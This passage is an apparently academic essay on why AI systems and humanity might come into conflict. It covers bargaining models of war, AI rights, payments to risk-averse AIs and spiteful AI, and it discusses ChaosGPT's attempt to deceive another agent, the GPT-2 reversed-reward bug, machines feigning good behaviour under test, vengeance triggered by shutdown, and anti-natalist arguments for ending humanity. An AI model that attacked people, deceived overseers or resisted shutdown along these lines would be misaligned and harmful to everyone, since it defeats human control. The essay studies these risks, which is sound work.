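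Salib and Goldstein also model a law against deleting AI systems. Under this law, when people exploit the machine and it obeys, the machine gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The machine does better by obeying than by fighting, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, so there is no war. But the peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to share, which is too little to give the machine more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The peace would also break down if people became kinder and left the machine alone, because it could then gain 5,000 by attacking them. And since the protection leaves people with less, the machine has reason to doubt that they will keep it in force.

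Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and a machine might repeatedly trade vaccine designs for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 points to each, which is more than a surprise attack. They cite evidence that trade also encourages peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

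The calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. With discounting, even an endless series of trades may not be enough to prevent an attack. If a machine valued each trade 0.1% less than the one before, the whole series would be worth only 3,000 to it, and a surprise attack would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic when they say that including discounting would, in general, just mean that more trades were needed. They acknowledge that mutual attack also remains a stable outcome even when both sides are patient, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too than to wait. They think that granting the rights would at least signal that people intend to trade.

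People must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which explains why a busy tax lawyer pays an accountant to do her tax return even though she could do it faster herself. A machine short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use its chips for more valuable work. But people need energy to live, and a machine short of energy would have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

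### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

The first-strike game does not allow the two sides to split what they are fighting over, although real opponents often can, and most conflicts end without a war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), therefore turns to the bargaining model that political scientists use to explain why only some conflicts end in war.

In a made-up example, a machine and humanity both want control of resources worth 100. If they fight, the machine wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. The machine can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and people can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the machine between 50 and 70 is therefore at least as good as war for both. The range is 20 wide because that is their combined loss from fighting. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*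 makes the general point that as long as war causes losses, there are settlements that both sides prefer to it, whatever their chances of winning.

Such a settlement may be bad for people. If the machine's chance of winning rises to 0.99, it can expect 89 from war and will demand at least that, which leaves people with 11 or less. They would still do better to accept, since they could expect −9 from fighting. A much stronger machine would probably also lose less in the fight. If it lost only 1, it would demand 98. For this reason, Goldstein limits his analysis to machines of roughly human-level power, and observes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills.

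If a deal always exists, something must prevent the two sides from reaching it, and that may be a disagreement about who would win. Suppose the machine puts its chance of victory at 0.8, while people put their own at 0.6. The machine will accept no less than 70 and people no less than 50, but there is only 100 to divide.

Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be unusually common between people and AI systems. Multiple-choice test scores are little help in predicting how a system would do in a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and machines to learn from. Nobody knows how well weapons designed to be used against people would work against software. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, put their own chance of victory at 100% and see no need to bargain. Telling each other the truth would help, but each side can get better terms by exaggerating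 its strength.

War can also break out when both sides know the odds, if neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose the machine would win with probability 0.3 today but with probability 0.9 next year. If people fight now, they can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If they wait, the machine will demand at least 80, leaving them with 20 at most. A lasting deal that gave the machine 30 would suit both sides today, but the machine cannot guarantee that it won't demand more once it is stronger. People therefore have reason to attack while the odds favor them, and a machine that foresees this has reason to attack first. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent such a change in the balance of power. He thinks AI makes the problem worse, because its capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps.

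Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. A machine that agrees to an off switch becomes less able to enforce the rest of the agreement, as do people who let a machine improve itself. Better technology for making binding promises might help. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that people cannot, though it is about bargaining among AIs. A machine's promise would reassure people only if they could check that the machine was bound by it.

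A war between people and machines might also be harder to contain than a war between states. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that armies limit their wars by observing conspicuous lines that both sides recognise, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. A machine may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders.

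He assumes that both sides are rational and explains how a war could begin even if neither hated the other and both would have preferred a settlement. He does not estimate how likely a war is.

### Paying a machine to cooperate

If a machine attacks people only because attacking serves its goals, people could try to offer it more for cooperating, but the offer might have to be very large. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has an even chance of taking over the universe and values each additional paperclip as much as the last. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation attractive, and it would probably not believe the offer.

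*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value additional money and computing power less the more they already have, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The main example is a system with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. Utility approaches 1 as wealth grows, so the system would value owning the universe hardly more than having $1,000.

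Suppose this system estimates that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also estimates only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebellion has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 times the utility of the payment, so cooperation becomes the better choice when the promised payment reaches about $394. That equals about 10 cents a day if the payment is spread over time and future payments are discounted at 10% a year. A system 10,000 times less averse to risk would require about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

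Offering to pay an AI for cooperating works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that an extremely powerful machine might be too confident of victory to take any such offer, and recommends making deals earlier, for example by paying weaker systems to admit that they are misaligned or to help with safety research. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because the system might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a larger but less certain wage.

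A more basic difficulty is that training would have to give the machine the right attitude to risk after failing to give it the right goals. The proposal's answer is that risk aversion is easy to reward accurately and that a rough approximation of it would be enough. This is plausible for small gambles, which developers can set up and score, but the gamble that matters is a real chance to take over the world, which nobody can reproduce in training.

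Another proposal from 2026 is to identify which of a machine's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, and to satisfy them as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers' control. For example, some systems may mainly seek a high score on each task. Developers could give them that score, plus a small bonus for good work so that they still had a reason to try. The systems would then have little reason to seize control of the scoring.

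An AI system that is given what it wants might become lazy, and a system might hide what it wants because it distrusts its developers or expects them to disapprove. Satisfying a system's preferences could also backfire if it wanted both high scores and power, because once it had the scores, the wish for power would have more influence over what it did. Even a system that had only preferences that were easy to satisfy might rebel if it were surer of winning than of its developers' good faith.

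### Whether mistreated machines would rebel

In *R.U.R.*, Radius resents taking orders, and Čapek thought that only something close to a person could have such a grievance. But a machine that feels neither resentment nor suffering can still have a reason to revolt if its treatment frustrates its goals. In the illustration above, the machine could expect 50 from war, so it would lose by fighting if people already let it have 55, but gain if they gave it 10 and would not negotiate.

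Goldstein thinks people will quite possibly enslave AI systems within existing states, which would give the systems a powerful incentive to start a civil war. He compares the two sides to ethnic groups living in the same country. Research he cites suggests that groups that once lived together peacefully may turn to violence when an old status hierarchy breaks down or when one group fears for its existence. Rapid progress in AI could make people fear for theirs, so they might start the fighting rather than the enslaved AI systems. Politicians might also blame AI systems for unemployment and attack them to distract voters.

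The comparison with slavery has limits. Enslaved people want freedom for themselves and their families, while an AI system that cared only about doing its assigned tasks would have no use for freedom. A machine whose goal was to control all the world's resources would have a reason to rebel however well people treated it. Treatment makes the most difference for systems whose goals differ from their owners' but would take only moderate resources to satisfy. A machine that wanted revenge for its own sake would be a case of spite, and better treatment might come too late to change its behaviour.

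There may also be moral reasons to treat AI systems well. Jeff Sebo, Robert Long and other scholars take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon deserve moral consideration. Salib and Goldstein would nonetheless not base AI rights on welfare, because philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing, scientists have several competing theories of consciousness, and people have a poor record of making sacrifices to protect animals that can plainly suffer. They think rights that also benefit people are more likely to last. They also think contract and property rights would serve the welfare of AI systems, because a system with its own resources could pursue whatever was good for it. Paying wages to risk-averse systems could likewise benefit both people and the systems.

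On other matters, welfare and safety conflict. Developers control AI systems by monitoring, retraining and switching them off. A government that did the equivalent to a person would be spying on, brainwashing and killing him. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to reproduce without oversight or to have comprehensive privacy. Copies of a system could soon outnumber people, and privacy would let it develop dangerous abilities unseen. They suggest that denying AI systems privacy, for example, might not be wrong if the systems do not value it for its own sake. That would not justify denying it to a system that did.

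## Machines that want people harmed

The machine in the bargaining example cared only about its own share of the resources. A spiteful machine would count people's losses from fighting as a gain, which gives it an additional reason to fight. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. Such an agent may value harming others in general, or only members of a particular group. It may also be vengeful, meaning that it values harming those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent that punishes offenders only to deter future offences is not vengeful, because it doesn't value the harm itself.

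"Malevolent" is a looser word, and some writers on AI extend it to indifference. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, discuss malevolent AI together with "unfriendly" AI, which may be neutral to people's needs rather than antagonistic to humanity. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, lists indifference to someone's suffering or death among his examples of malevolence, and suspects that selfish thinking underlies many evil acts. By these standards the paperclip maximiser is malevolent, though it is not spiteful, because it would not give up a single paperclip to make anyone worse off.

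### What spite does to a bargain

A simple formula expresses general spite:

utility = own payoff − w × the other side's payoff

The weight w measures how spiteful the agent is. At w = 0 the agent is indifferent to the other side, and a negative w would make it benevolent. At w = 0.5 it would give up 1 unit of its own payoff to make the other side lose more than 2. For a vengeful agent, w rises after an offence. An agent with a grudge against one group has a separate, higher w for that group.

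In the earlier example, with resources worth 100 at stake, war would leave the machine with 50 on average and people with 30. With w = 0.5, the machine values war at 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35. A deal that gives it x leaves people with 100 − x, so it values the deal at x − 0.5 × (100 − x). This matches the value of war when x is about 57. People, who are not spiteful here, still accept anything that leaves them at least 30. The range of x that both sides prefer to war therefore shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–70.

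Peace costs people more, but it remains possible. In this model, no amount of spite on the machine's side alone rules out a deal, because its minimum climbs towards 70 as w grows and never gets there. The result is different if people hate the machine as much as it hates them:

| w | Machine's share in acceptable deals, if only the machine is spiteful | The same, if both sides are equally spiteful |
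|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–70 | 50–70 |
| 0.5 | 57–70 | 57–63 |
| 1 | 60–70 | 60 only |
| 2 | 63–70 | None |

When both sides have w = 1, each cares only about how far ahead of the other it ends up. War takes 10 from both and leaves the expected gap unchanged, so neither gains anything by avoiding it. When w is above 1 for both, each side would rather both lose 10 than neither lose anything.

Spite also makes other obstacles to peace more dangerous, such as disagreement about who would win. Suppose the machine puts its chance of winning at 0.75, while people put the machine's chance at 0.6. An indifferent machine would demand at least 65, which people would accept. A spiteful machine with w = 0.5 would demand nearly 72, and people would rather fight. As Macé and colleagues explain, a spiteful agent minds the destruction less because the other side suffers too, and values victory more because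 the other side ends up with less.

The worst case may be one in which people and the machine have nothing left to bargain about. A machine that attacks people as a means to an end has no reason to continue once they cannot interfere with it. But a spiteful machine, one that places even a slight value on people being harmed, gains by harming them whenever it can do so without giving up anything else it wants, and it gains more the worse off they are. This is why spite comes up in discussions of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

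### How training could produce spite

A machine presumably needs some idea of what people want before it can want to frustrate them. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, connects spite with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Ward writes that preferences about other people's preferences "enable a capacity for spite or malevolence", and that a machine also needs them to care about people's preferences for their own sake. If so, developers cannot make a machine capable of such care without also making it capable of spite. Ward does not claim that spite requires these preferences, although the definition above suggests that it does. A cruder machine might learn to lower a rival's score without any notion that someone wanted it to be high, and could do just as much damage.

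Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might select for spite. In the first, spite works as a commitment device, something that makes an agent's threats believable. In the bargaining example, if the two sides always settle halfway between their limits, an indifferent machine gets 60, while a machine with w = 0.5 gets about 63 because people know it would rather fight than accept less than 57. Training that keeps the agents with the highest payoffs would then tend to keep the spiteful ones, even though nobody rewarded them for harming anyone.

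One reader, commenting on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, found this contradictory because spite that serves as a bargaining tool looks instrumental. The usefulness of spite explains why training keeps the preference, but the agent wants the harm for its own sake. People likewise eat sweets because they like them, not because the taste was useful to their ancestors. Spite gives an advantage in bargaining only if others can see it. In the evolutionary models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection does not favour preferences about other agents when the others cannot observe those preferences.

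In the second, more direct route, developers select agents by relative performance, so an agent can succeed by harming a rival. For example, each agent in a two-player game might choose between earning 3 points and earning 1 point while destroying 4 of its rival's. Earning 3 is better if developers keep agents with high scores, but sabotage is better if they keep whichever agent finishes ahead, because it adds 5 to the agent's lead instead of 3. An agent that maximises its lead is maximising its own payoff minus the other's, which is the formula for spite with w = 1. The pressure to sabotage should be weaker with more competitors, since damaging one of 99 rivals does not set back the other 98.

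Rewarding an AI system for causing harm does not necessarily make it want harm for its own sake. A chess program learns to ruin its opponent's position, but it may have learned only to win, or something narrower, without wanting the opponent to suffer. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that competition favoured vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in human evolution, and argue that competitive training could favour similar dispositions in AI systems. But they say it is still largely unknown whether rewarding agents for doing better than others makes them more prone to conflict than rewarding them for their absolute performance.

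In an experiment on selection by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), populations of agents based on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. The Claude agents cooperated roughly 80 to 90% of the time throughout. The GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini agents frequently fell below 60%. These are old models, and a fall in cooperation does not show spite, because an agent may stop cooperating simply to benefit itself. But the experiment suggests that the same selection pressure can have very different effects on models of similar ability.

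The third route is imitation. People often retaliate even when it does them no good, and a system that learns from their behaviour, or from their judgements of its behaviour, may infer that retaliation is worth pursuing for its own sake. It could also pick up related habits, such as the "fixed-pie error" mentioned by Hammond and colleagues, in which negotiators wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Someone who makes this mistake may wish no one ill but still treats every bargain as a contest with w = 1.

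Finally, spite might come from faulty generalisation, in which a system applies the wrong lesson from its training to new situations. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal for ever. As long as the threat prevents betrayal, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. The first betrayal, real or apparent, could then trigger a wildly excessive response. A network might also learn a simple urge to hurt traitors more easily than it learns to calculate how much punishment is enough to deter them. Hammond and colleagues accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish, but call vengefulness "a crude instrument for this purpose".

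### Machines built to do harm

Someone could also build a harmful machine on purpose, without any accident of training. Pistono and Yampolskiy observed that research on AI safety dealt almost entirely with unintended harm, and argued that systems built to do harm could be a much more serious problem. They defended publishing on the subject by pointing to computer security, where researchers publish attacks as well as defenses, but they left out any design details that would help an attacker and could not quickly be countered.

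Their list of people who might want such a machine includes armies, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, people who want to die and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. It also includes people who want to prove that AI is not dangerous, and unethical safety researchers in search of funding. Few of these would want humanity as a whole to suffer, though doomsday cults are the clearest exception. A corporation that wants a monopoly, or a government that wants control of its citizens, would build a machine to harm particular people as a means to that end. For most of those listed, a worldwide catastrophe would mean that they had lost control of the machine or that it had gone far beyond their aims.

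Pistono and Yampolskiy think that secrecy and the absence of expert oversight make both deliberate and accidental disasters more likely, so they prefer open source code. But they concede that publishing a safe system's code might let people with little technical skill make it dangerous, and they do not know how to prevent that. Özkural rejects the argument that a misprogrammed AI could wipe out humanity, but he shares their concern about human wrongdoers. He thinks it is a fallacy to expect an intelligent machine to have a human-like personality, and that people should worry instead about whoever uses robots for "their evil deeds".

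In April 2023 a user told an AI program to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). The program was Auto-GPT, which was new and let a language model work towards a goal in repeated steps. The user named it ChaosGPT and set it to run without stopping. It searched the web for destructive weapons, read about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It then asked a second AI agent for help, but that agent replied that it was devoted to peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the agent into helping, failed, and went back to searching the web. When Vice reported the story, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

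The attempt failed largely because of the limits of the agents of the time, which, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. The failure is not very reassuring, because a better agent might have got further with the same order. The episode is better evidence that some people will give an agent such an order, since this was one of the first things anybody did with Auto-GPT and it took only a typed instruction.

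It is harder to decide whether ChaosGPT was spiteful. One of its tweets called human beings destructive and selfish and said they must be eliminated, which reads like a moral judgement. But the user set the goal and could have chosen a harmless one, so the motive, whether malice, curiosity or a joke, was the user's. This distinction would not matter to the people endangered by a more capable version, but it would affect how to stop it. Offering the machine a better deal would be pointless, so anyone trying to stop it would have to stop the person giving the orders or make sure the machine refused them.

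### A reversed objective

A machine can also end up working against people because of a mistake in its code. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI describe one such case, which occurred while they were adapting their language model GPT-2. Their method starts with people judging samples of text. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the language model towards text that the reward model scores highly. Training on this score alone can produce strange text, so the researchers subtracted a penalty that grows as the model departs from the language it originally learned. In simplified form, the model maximised

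r − β × KL

where r is the reward model's score, KL measures the departure from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model in effect maximised −r − β × KL. It was trained to produce the text that people would rate lowest, while still writing natural language. The researchers had told their human judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever opening it was given. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to halt an assembly line would have allowed any of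 the judges to stop the run.

The GPT-2 case matters because the error was so small, even though GPT-2 did not wish anyone harm and low ratings for a piece of text are far less serious than human misery. Reversing the objective of a system designed to give people what they want produces a system whose utility is minus people's payoff, with no interests of its own to moderate it. The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, is indifferent to people. The more accurately the original objective captured what people value, the worse the reversed version would be for them.

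In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) advises designers to keep well away from any AI design that could lead to a fate worse than death, by which he means any outcome worse than a machine quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. One example is a system that contains an exact description of what people value, built before its designers are certain that it will pursue those values. Such a system could aim at the opposite of what people value, which a machine without the description could not do. This makes the advice awkward for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by teaching it human values in full.

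A complete reversal of a system's objective should be easy to catch. The reversal in OpenAI's GPT-2 was obvious to anyone who read the output, and most developers would check a system's output before releasing it. If an update reversed the objective of a system already in use, there would be less time to react. A more capable system with a reversed objective might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well until release, which GPT-2 could not do.

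Smaller reversals are common. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe flipped preferences, where the recorded choice is the opposite of what the person would prefer, as ubiquitous in human feedback, and propose a training method that withstands them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports the effect of systematic reversal on reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. The models came to prefer harmful answers to general questions as well. A control model trained on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, did not. The result closely resembles the hostile personas that language models can adopt after narrow training. The experiment does not show that scattered labelling errors would have the same effect, because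 the researchers chose pairs that all favoured the harmful answer.

### How narrow the target is

An obvious objection to expecting spiteful machines is that very few goals are spiteful. Most possible goals, such as counting sand or making paperclips, do not refer to people's preferences. A spiteful goal has to refer to them and give them negative weight. If a machine's goals were drawn at random, that weight would almost always be zero, and there would be no reason to expect spite more often than benevolence. This is why most writers on AI risk treat indifference as the more likely danger.

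But counting goals is as doubtful a guide here as it was to whether machines would seek power. Developers train systems on what people say and prefer, so goals that refer to people's preferences are much more likely than they would be in a random draw. This makes both benevolence and spite more likely. Competition between agents also pushes w in one particular direction. The objection doesn't apply to machines deliberately built to want people harmed, because the rarity of a goal matters much less when someone chooses it on purpose.

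Human behaviour supports the objection for only one of the three kinds of spite that Macé and colleagues describe. Although evolution has had a long time to produce spite, they note that a general preference for doing others great harm unconditionally is rare in people. They describe a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoers, however, as ubiquitous. Spite towards outsiders is also more widespread than the general kind, and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes. A machine that learned from human behaviour would therefore be most likely to acquire spite that depends on a trigger.

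Much human revenge also seems to have purposes beyond deterrence. Macé and colleagues rely on a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, who report that people in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they care more about whether it fits the offence than whether it will prevent another. Some religions have even imagined eternal torment for sinners, a penalty out of proportion to any crime.

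Triggered spite would be difficult to detect in a machine. A vengeful system might be helpful for years because nobody had given it cause for revenge, so good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence against this form of spite. The most likely trigger would be an attempt to shut the system down or retrain it, which people would make just when they had begun to distrust it. This is speculation, and no experiment described here has found a vengeful final goal in an AI system.

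Traits related to spite might help testers detect it in AI systems. A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cites a study of 1,261 people by Moshagen and colleagues (2018), in which spitefulness correlated strongly with psychopathy (0.74) and less strongly with sadism and Machiavellianism (0.59 each). If these traits also occurred together in AI systems, signs of one would be a warning of the others. However, they may occur together in people for evolutionary reasons that do not apply to machines.

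### Removing spite from a machine with the wrong goals

Wanting people harmed is a narrow target, so a small change in training might be enough to avoid it. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and replacing games in which one side must lose with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could also remove pointless retaliation from the human examples that a system imitates. Unusually, these measures are meant to help even if every attempt to give the machine the right goals has failed. A machine with the wrong goals but no spite would at least be easier to bargain with, and would have no reason to torment anyone as an end in itself.

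Whether anyone can shape a machine's goals in this way depends on how training forms them. A system may pick up rough motives early in training, and some of these may become its final goal. Developers would then have to predict which motives a given kind of training instils and which of those will last. Alternatively, the early stages may hardly matter, and the goal may depend on what training rewards and which solutions a network learns most readily. In that case a less competitive reward might be enough, unless the system ended up only pretending to share the goal. Macé and colleagues are not confident that the attempt would work in either case, and defend it partly because some of the measures may require few resources.

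It is also hard in practice to tell spite from justified punishment. People will want AI systems that represent them to resist threats and sometimes to punish cheating, so a test would have to distinguish a system that punishes to deter from one that punishes because it values the harm. Removing spite could even leave people worse off. In the bargaining example, a machine without spite settles for 50 instead of 57, which is good for people when the machine is their opponent but bad when it negotiates for them against a hostile rival. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because the rival may not know how spiteful the machine is or may already have committed to a strategy. They judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely" to do good than harm.

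## Machines that judge humanity better gone

A machine could conclude, without wanting to hurt anyone, that humanity should come to an end. It might condemn people for what they do to one another and to animals, or pity them and think they would have been better off never being born. Philosophers have defended both lines of thought, though hardly any recommend violence.

### Misanthropy without hatred

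Dictionaries define misanthropy as hatred of mankind, but Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, defines it as "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". He builds on the philosopher David E. Cooper, who treats misanthropy as a critical verdict on humankind as a whole. To support this verdict, the misanthrope has to show that human failings occur almost everywhere and that ordinary ways of living keep them going. Otherwise, a critic can reply that the worst failings belong to a few psychopaths, or to exceptional times such as civil wars. The misanthrope need not believe that human nature is bad, or hate anyone in particular. Jonathan Swift, for example, detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved individuals such as John, Peter and Thomas.

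Norlock (2021) calls such definitions revisionary because most people assume that misanthropy involves hatred. Daily Philosophy's *Misanthropes* reports that some philosophers still defend that older view. The newer definition is more useful for discussing machines, because a machine might judge humanity whether or not it could hate.

Kidd describes four ways of living with the verdict. The Enemy of Mankind, a figure he takes from Immanuel Kant, wants to do people harm. The Fugitive, also from Kant, keeps away from them. The Activist tries to reform them, as Confucius did by teaching, reviving rituals and advising rulers. The Quietist, such as the Daoist Zhuangzi, lives modestly among people and avoids their ambitions. The verdict alone does not determine which of these a misanthrope becomes. For example, a Buddhist who condemns humanity cannot consistently become its Enemy, because Buddhist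 precepts forbid hatred and violence.

Human misanthropes are quiet partly because they are weak, so their quietness is not good evidence that a misanthropic machine would be peaceful. Cooper recommends quietism in part because he cannot see how any individual could help to change humanity dramatically, and Confucius scaled back his projects late in life after many failures. A superintelligence would have less reason to give up. Even an Activist, rather than an Enemy, could be frightening, since with enough power it could reform people by force. A Public Seminar review (2024) of a later book by Cooper quotes his view that a selfish and avaricious society lacks "the moral resources to reform itself". A powerful machine that agreed might impose the reform from outside. Whether it did would depend more on its other values, such as respect for people's freedom, than on its opinion of them.

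### Benatar's two arguments against having children

Anti-natalism is the view that having children is always or usually wrong. Its best-known living defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, has two arguments for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* classes one as philanthropic and the other as misanthropic.

Benatar's philanthropic argument, from *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), is about harm to the person who is born. Every life contains some pain. Benatar holds that if a person never exists, the absence of that pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad because nobody misses it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. He adds that even the best lives are much worse than people think. The argument covers all sentient beings, and only a life with no pain would escape it.

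Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, turns to the harm that new people do to others:

1. People have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
2. Human beings cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
3. People therefore have a presumptive duty not to create new human beings.

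To support the first premise, Benatar imagines someone breeding an animal as destructive as human beings are, and expects that everyone would condemn the breeder. For the second, he cites genocides and, at length, the treatment of animals. People slaughter more than 63 billion land animals a year for food, and he estimates that an average meat-eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. The duty is presumptive because a good enough reason could override it, and the good that people do might be such a reason. Benatar replies that this good would have to outweigh the harm to animals as well as to people, and he doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder. If people stopped killing animals and each other, the misanthropic argument would lose most of its force, but the philanthropic one would barely be affected.

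Benatar does not recommend killing on either ground. He thinks a life not worth starting may well be worth continuing, because people who already exist have an interest in staying alive. He concludes from his misanthropic premise only that people should not have children, and he would not even make contraception compulsory.

A machine might extend this argument from not conceiving people to killing them. Most of the harm a young meat-eater will do is still to come, as it is for a child not yet conceived. A machine that accepted the two premises and decided only by adding up harms could find a reason to kill him. Only his own interest in living, or a separate principle such as a right to life, would count against killing him. The machine would need to give that interest or right a great deal of weight for it to outweigh the harm to more than a thousand animals.

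### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger brought anti-natalism and superintelligence together in an essay for the website Edge. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes a machine that reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is benevolent, and people recognise it as a better moral reasoner than they are.
2. It discovers that conscious lives on Earth contain far more suffering and frustration than the creatures living them notice, and almost never reach even a neutral balance.
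3. It finds that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness.
4. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.

In Metzinger's scenario, a superintelligence concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on the planet, and "decides to act benevolently". He presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and assigns it no probability. He wants to show that a superior machine could conceivably adopt anti-natalism for purely ethical reasons. He notes that anti-natalists generally don't call for killing anyone. They think humanity should end peacefully, by having no more children.

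Metzinger stipulates the first premise. His machine respects people's interests and the values they gave it, so there is "no value alignment problem". Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence would not guarantee such respect. Metzinger also does not think there are moral facts for an intelligent machine to discover. The machine's authority comes from knowing more about people than they do, and from finding the best way to make their moral intuitions consistent.

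In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce suffering, Gloor argues that this leaves the scenario underdetermined. Before people could build an ethical machine, they would have to define "ethics" precisely, and they disagree about what it means. If they taught the machine by example, they would face the same difficulty in choosing the examples. A machine that inferred people's values from their choices would see that nearly all of them choose to go on living, so it could never find that choice biased. A machine that worked out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed might find a bias, but there are many ways to work this out, and the builders would have to pick one.

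This is a problem for any artificial moral authority, and it is worse for Metzinger because he denies that there are moral facts. Someone who wants both to prevent suffering and to go on living can become consistent by giving up either wish, and Metzinger's account gives no reason to give up the wish to go on living rather than the other.

Metzinger concedes that the second premise might be false. Benatar supports a similar premise with evidence that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, and that rich and poor people rate their happiness almost equally. Metzinger adds an "existence bias", an evolved craving in every creature to continue existing. But a bias in people's ratings doesn't show that their lives are bad. If someone rates her life at 8 out of 10, where 5 is neutral, and optimism has added 2 points, her life is still better than neutral. A machine that dismisses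 all reports of contentment as bias needs an independent measure of suffering, which Metzinger does not supply. Gloor objects that suffering and happiness are not all that matters, because people also have goals that give their lives meaning.

Metzinger bases the third premise on the common intuition that helping someone who suffers is more urgent than making a contented person happier. Gloor has some sympathy with this, but notes that other philosophers treat suffering and happiness as symmetrical. The intuition is also too weak to support the conclusion. In a life with 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, suffering would have to count more than four times as heavily as happiness for the life to be bad on balance. With 55 units of happiness and 45 of suffering, a weight of 1.25 would be enough. The more happiness lives contain relative to suffering, the more heavily the third premise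 must weigh suffering, and Metzinger does not specify how much priority his machine would give it.

The fourth premise is true, but it supports less than Metzinger's machine concludes. Nobody benefits from not existing either, so it is odd to say that non-existence is in anyone's "best interest". Benatar's asymmetry might supply the missing support, but the philosopher Thaddeus Metz proposes a symmetrical alternative, on which the absence of pain is merely not bad and the absence of pleasure merely not good. *Against Anti-natalism* gives the example of a playground where a happy child scrapes her knee and soon runs off to play again. An anti-natalist has to prefer a barren planet to that playground. The premise also doesn't support killing, since people who already exist can lose a great deal by dying.

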